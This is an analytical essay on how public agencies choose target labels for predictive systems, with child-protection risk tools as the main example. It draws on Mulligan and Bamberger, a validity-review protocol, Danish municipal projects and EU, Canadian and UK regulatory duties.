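Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that an agency makes policy when it buys or builds a predictive system, and that it should have to justify that policy in public. They identify five kinds of design decision that can set policy: what the system optimises, the target variable, the type of model, the training data and the way staff interact with the output. They write that the choice of target variable has "sweeping policy implications", and give the example of criminal risk assessment that uses new arrests to stand for new crimes.

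In 2002, the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores serving East African Muslim communities from accepting food stamps after a system flagged large purchases made minutes apart and totals in whole dollars as signs of fraud. A reporter found ordinary explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, so purchases came close together. Many families lacked transport and bought a lot on each trip, sometimes spending $150 on a whole goat. Customers also ordered meat by the dollar rather than the pound. The choice to use one model of suspicious behaviour for every community was a policy decision, but the department had treated it as a technical one.

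In American administrative law, a court can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not reach it through reasoning. Mulligan and Bamberger want important design choices held to the same standard, with expert analysis and public participation. Federal law currently exempts contracts and internal management from the usual policymaking procedures. The tax authority, for example, has called its predictive modelling "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public comment. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* points out that Mulligan and Bamberger do not want every technology purchase to go through the full policymaking process.

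Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. The county was therefore unusually open, and it published an ethics review, but neither step produced a public argument for predicting removal rather than injury. Under Mulligan and Bamberger's approach, the county would have had to set out both options, explain its choice and answer objections.

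An agency can combine the two positions if it justifies a target in public before comparing models. Accuracy at predicting that target is then a good reason to prefer one model to another, but it cannot justify the target itself.

Mulligan and Bamberger also recommend "contestable design", which exposes the values built into a system and lets people challenge them while it is in use. A child welfare hotline could show its workers two scores, one from a model trained on removals and another from a model trained on injuries. A worker who saw scores of 18 and 6 for the same child would know that the choice of label mattered in that case.

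### A protocol for questioning the label

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, by Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, offers a more structured review. A model is valid if it predicts what its designers think it predicts. The researchers treat validity as a precondition for judging a model's fairness, because a fairness test on the wrong target reveals little. Their outline of a protocol has five parts:

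1. Describe the decision, its aims and the decisions that come before and after it.
2. Ask whether the label measures the construct.
3. Ask whether there is evidence that each feature is a real risk or protective factor.
4. Compare the people in the training data with those on whom the agency will use the model.
5. Weigh the answers against other considerations, such as efficiency.

In the second part, reviewers write down the question they would ask an oracle that knew the future. For child protection, the sample answer is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Reviewers then list the outcomes the agency has recorded and explain how each differs from this ideal, and for whom. According to the sample answer, families of colour and poorer families are more likely to be reported again whatever their real risk, but the agency at least has a record of repeat calls for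 every family, whereas it records removals only after an investigation.

Reviewers also check whether the label might be measuring a related concept by mistake. A label based on removal, for example, might measure poverty or how closely public services watch a family. The cancer check by the designers of Allegheny's tool was a test of this kind, and its results for children who were not Black were not reassuring. Reviewers can also compare the label with a second measure of the same construct, but Coston, Kawakami and colleagues repeat a warning that the second measure may have the same faults. For instance, if a county checks removals against upheld allegations, both measures come from its own staff.

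The protocol would have filled the gap in Dare and Gambrill's review, since anyone answering the oracle question would notice that the tool predicts something else. Values would still enter the review, because reviewers who write "injury" as the oracle's question disagree about what matters with those who write "harm or neglect". The researchers present the protocol only as an outline, and say that affected groups and practitioners must help write the detailed questions.

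### Four Danish projects

Ratner and Schrøder studied the effects of public scrutiny in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*. They followed all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection between 2017 and 2022, using 39 interviews, 63 project documents and 45 media articles. None was fully implemented.

The municipality of Gladsaxe wanted to find children at risk before anyone reported them, by combining data such as parents' unemployment and missed dental appointments. Its managers thought the system had an ethical advantage because staff would see only the families the algorithm picked out. In March 2018 the government cited the idea in a plan aimed at what it called "ghettos", and the press attacked it as surveillance of families. Several parties withdrew their support. Gladsaxe could not combine the data without a change in the law, so it shelved the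 project.

RISK was the research project behind the Danish model that gave teenagers higher scores than babies. Its own ethics report of October 2018 called it "ethically sound to test the tool in practice", partly because social workers already made difficult assessments every day. Dare and Gambrill had used much the same argument. A magazine working with a science student then found that the scores rose with age, and critics questioned whether the tests were legal. A government attorney twice concluded that they were legal, but the researchers gave up testing on real cases and used artificial ones instead.

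Ratner and Schrøder suggest that the age bias may arise because schools send more reports than daycare centres, so older children dominate the data. Having more older children in the data would not by itself raise their scores. But RISK's label counted a severe new report as maltreatment, so frequent reporting by schools could have produced more positives among older children, in which case the bias again came through the label.

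The other two municipalities tried to avoid the same outcome by limiting what their systems did. One built a model to identify urgent reports among about 7,000 a year, but showed caseworkers its results only after they had set their own priorities. The model's accuracy was low and staff did not trust it. The other built a program to find reports in an email inbox and mark the urgent ones. It introduced the program to staff as a new colleague called "Naomi Notifications", and later dropped it as a waste of 40,000 kroner a year.

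Controversy therefore stopped a doubtful system and exposed a bias that an ethics report had not prevented. But it mainly narrowed what the algorithms were allowed to do, and did not lead to a better label. The apparently harmless email program was trained to do what caseworkers did, only faster, so it copied past judgements more directly than the prediction model had. The order of the emails can matter a great deal to a child whose report ends up at the bottom of the list.

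### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The act's list of high-risk uses does not name child protection screening, so it is less clear whether a hotline tool would count. The act's *Article 10*, published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their training data properly, including its origin, its "labelling", and assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure". Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", as quoted in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*.

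These duties cover the label, though they don't mention past decisions. If they had applied to Amsterdam's Smart Check, the city would have had to record what it assumed the label "investigation-worthy" measured, which might have exposed the ambiguity before the pilot. But a developer could write that foster care is assumed to measure danger and never test that assumption. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that the law does not define how to detect bias at all. A city could therefore test its model against its own labels and miss any bias they contain.

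The agencies that use the systems have a second duty. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy most high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*, a summary by the compliance publisher The Art of Service, the assessment covers how the agency will use the system, whom it will affect, the risks to their rights, human oversight and the response if something goes wrong. The agency then notifies the supervising authority of the results. None of these items concerns the label or the decisions behind it, though a careful agency could discuss both under the risks to rights.

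The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays both duties, which will now apply to this class of system from December 2, 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A Dutch or Danish city could therefore run an older model for several more years before it had to document its label.

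The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. It lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs "influence inputs for future operations", which describes a model retrained on investigations it prompted. The permission could help an auditor who needs to compare labels between ethnic groups, but the amendment does not require these additional organisations to look for bias.

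Canada made algorithmic impact assessments compulsory for government agencies in 2019, as Coston, Kawakami and colleagues report. Under this rule, part of a federal directive on automated decision-making, departments answer a questionnaire that gives each system one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. The directive also requires departments to test their data for unintended bias, which could include bias from past decisions. It applies to federal departments, but provinces run most child protection, so a provincial agency could train a model on past child removals without completing the assessment.

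The British government's Data Ethics Framework is more relevant, because it has officials consider whether their data may contain historical bias. But Coston, Kawakami and colleagues find that it does not cover proxy outcomes. An official could report that past removals were biased without considering whether removal was the right thing to predict.

### Can a review change the outcome?

An agency that chooses its own reviewers also influences which questions they answer. Allegheny's reviewers judged the tool the county had planned, and the county quoted their most favourable sentence in its reply. This does not show that the reviewers were biased, and an invited review has advantages, including access to designs and staff. The county also published the review, so others can see what it left out. Agencies could reduce their influence by letting an outside body choose the reviewers and by requiring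 them to answer a fixed question about what the score predicts. Outsiders also need enough access to do their own audits, as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group had for the Allegheny tool.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues argue that the yes-or-no questions in checklists discourage discussion, and that asking whether a team has completed every step before release implies that release will follow. They would ask whether a model is appropriate at all. That is a better question, but their protocol gives reviewers no power to stop a project. In Denmark, the legal obstacle that stopped Gladsaxe was more effective than any ethics document. A law could create a similar obstacle for labels by requiring an elected council or a regulator to approve the target before an agency uses the model. The European assessment requires notification, which is weaker than approval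 but would at least give a regulator something to question.

The main difficulty is that reviewers have no agreed way to rank the values they uncover. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits has criticised attempts to build values into technology for inferring what is right from what people value. Even if a majority of parents preferred the removal label, the minority could have the better argument.

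Reviewers can sometimes reject a label without settling a dispute over values, because another label is better by every standard anyone has proposed. Allegheny's designers found repeat calls worse than removals on several counts, and people who disagree about the value of family privacy could still agree to drop repeat calls as a label. Removal and injury are harder to compare, since each captures dangers that the other misses. The county needs officials whom voters can replace to make that choice, publish their reasons and set a date to reconsider it.
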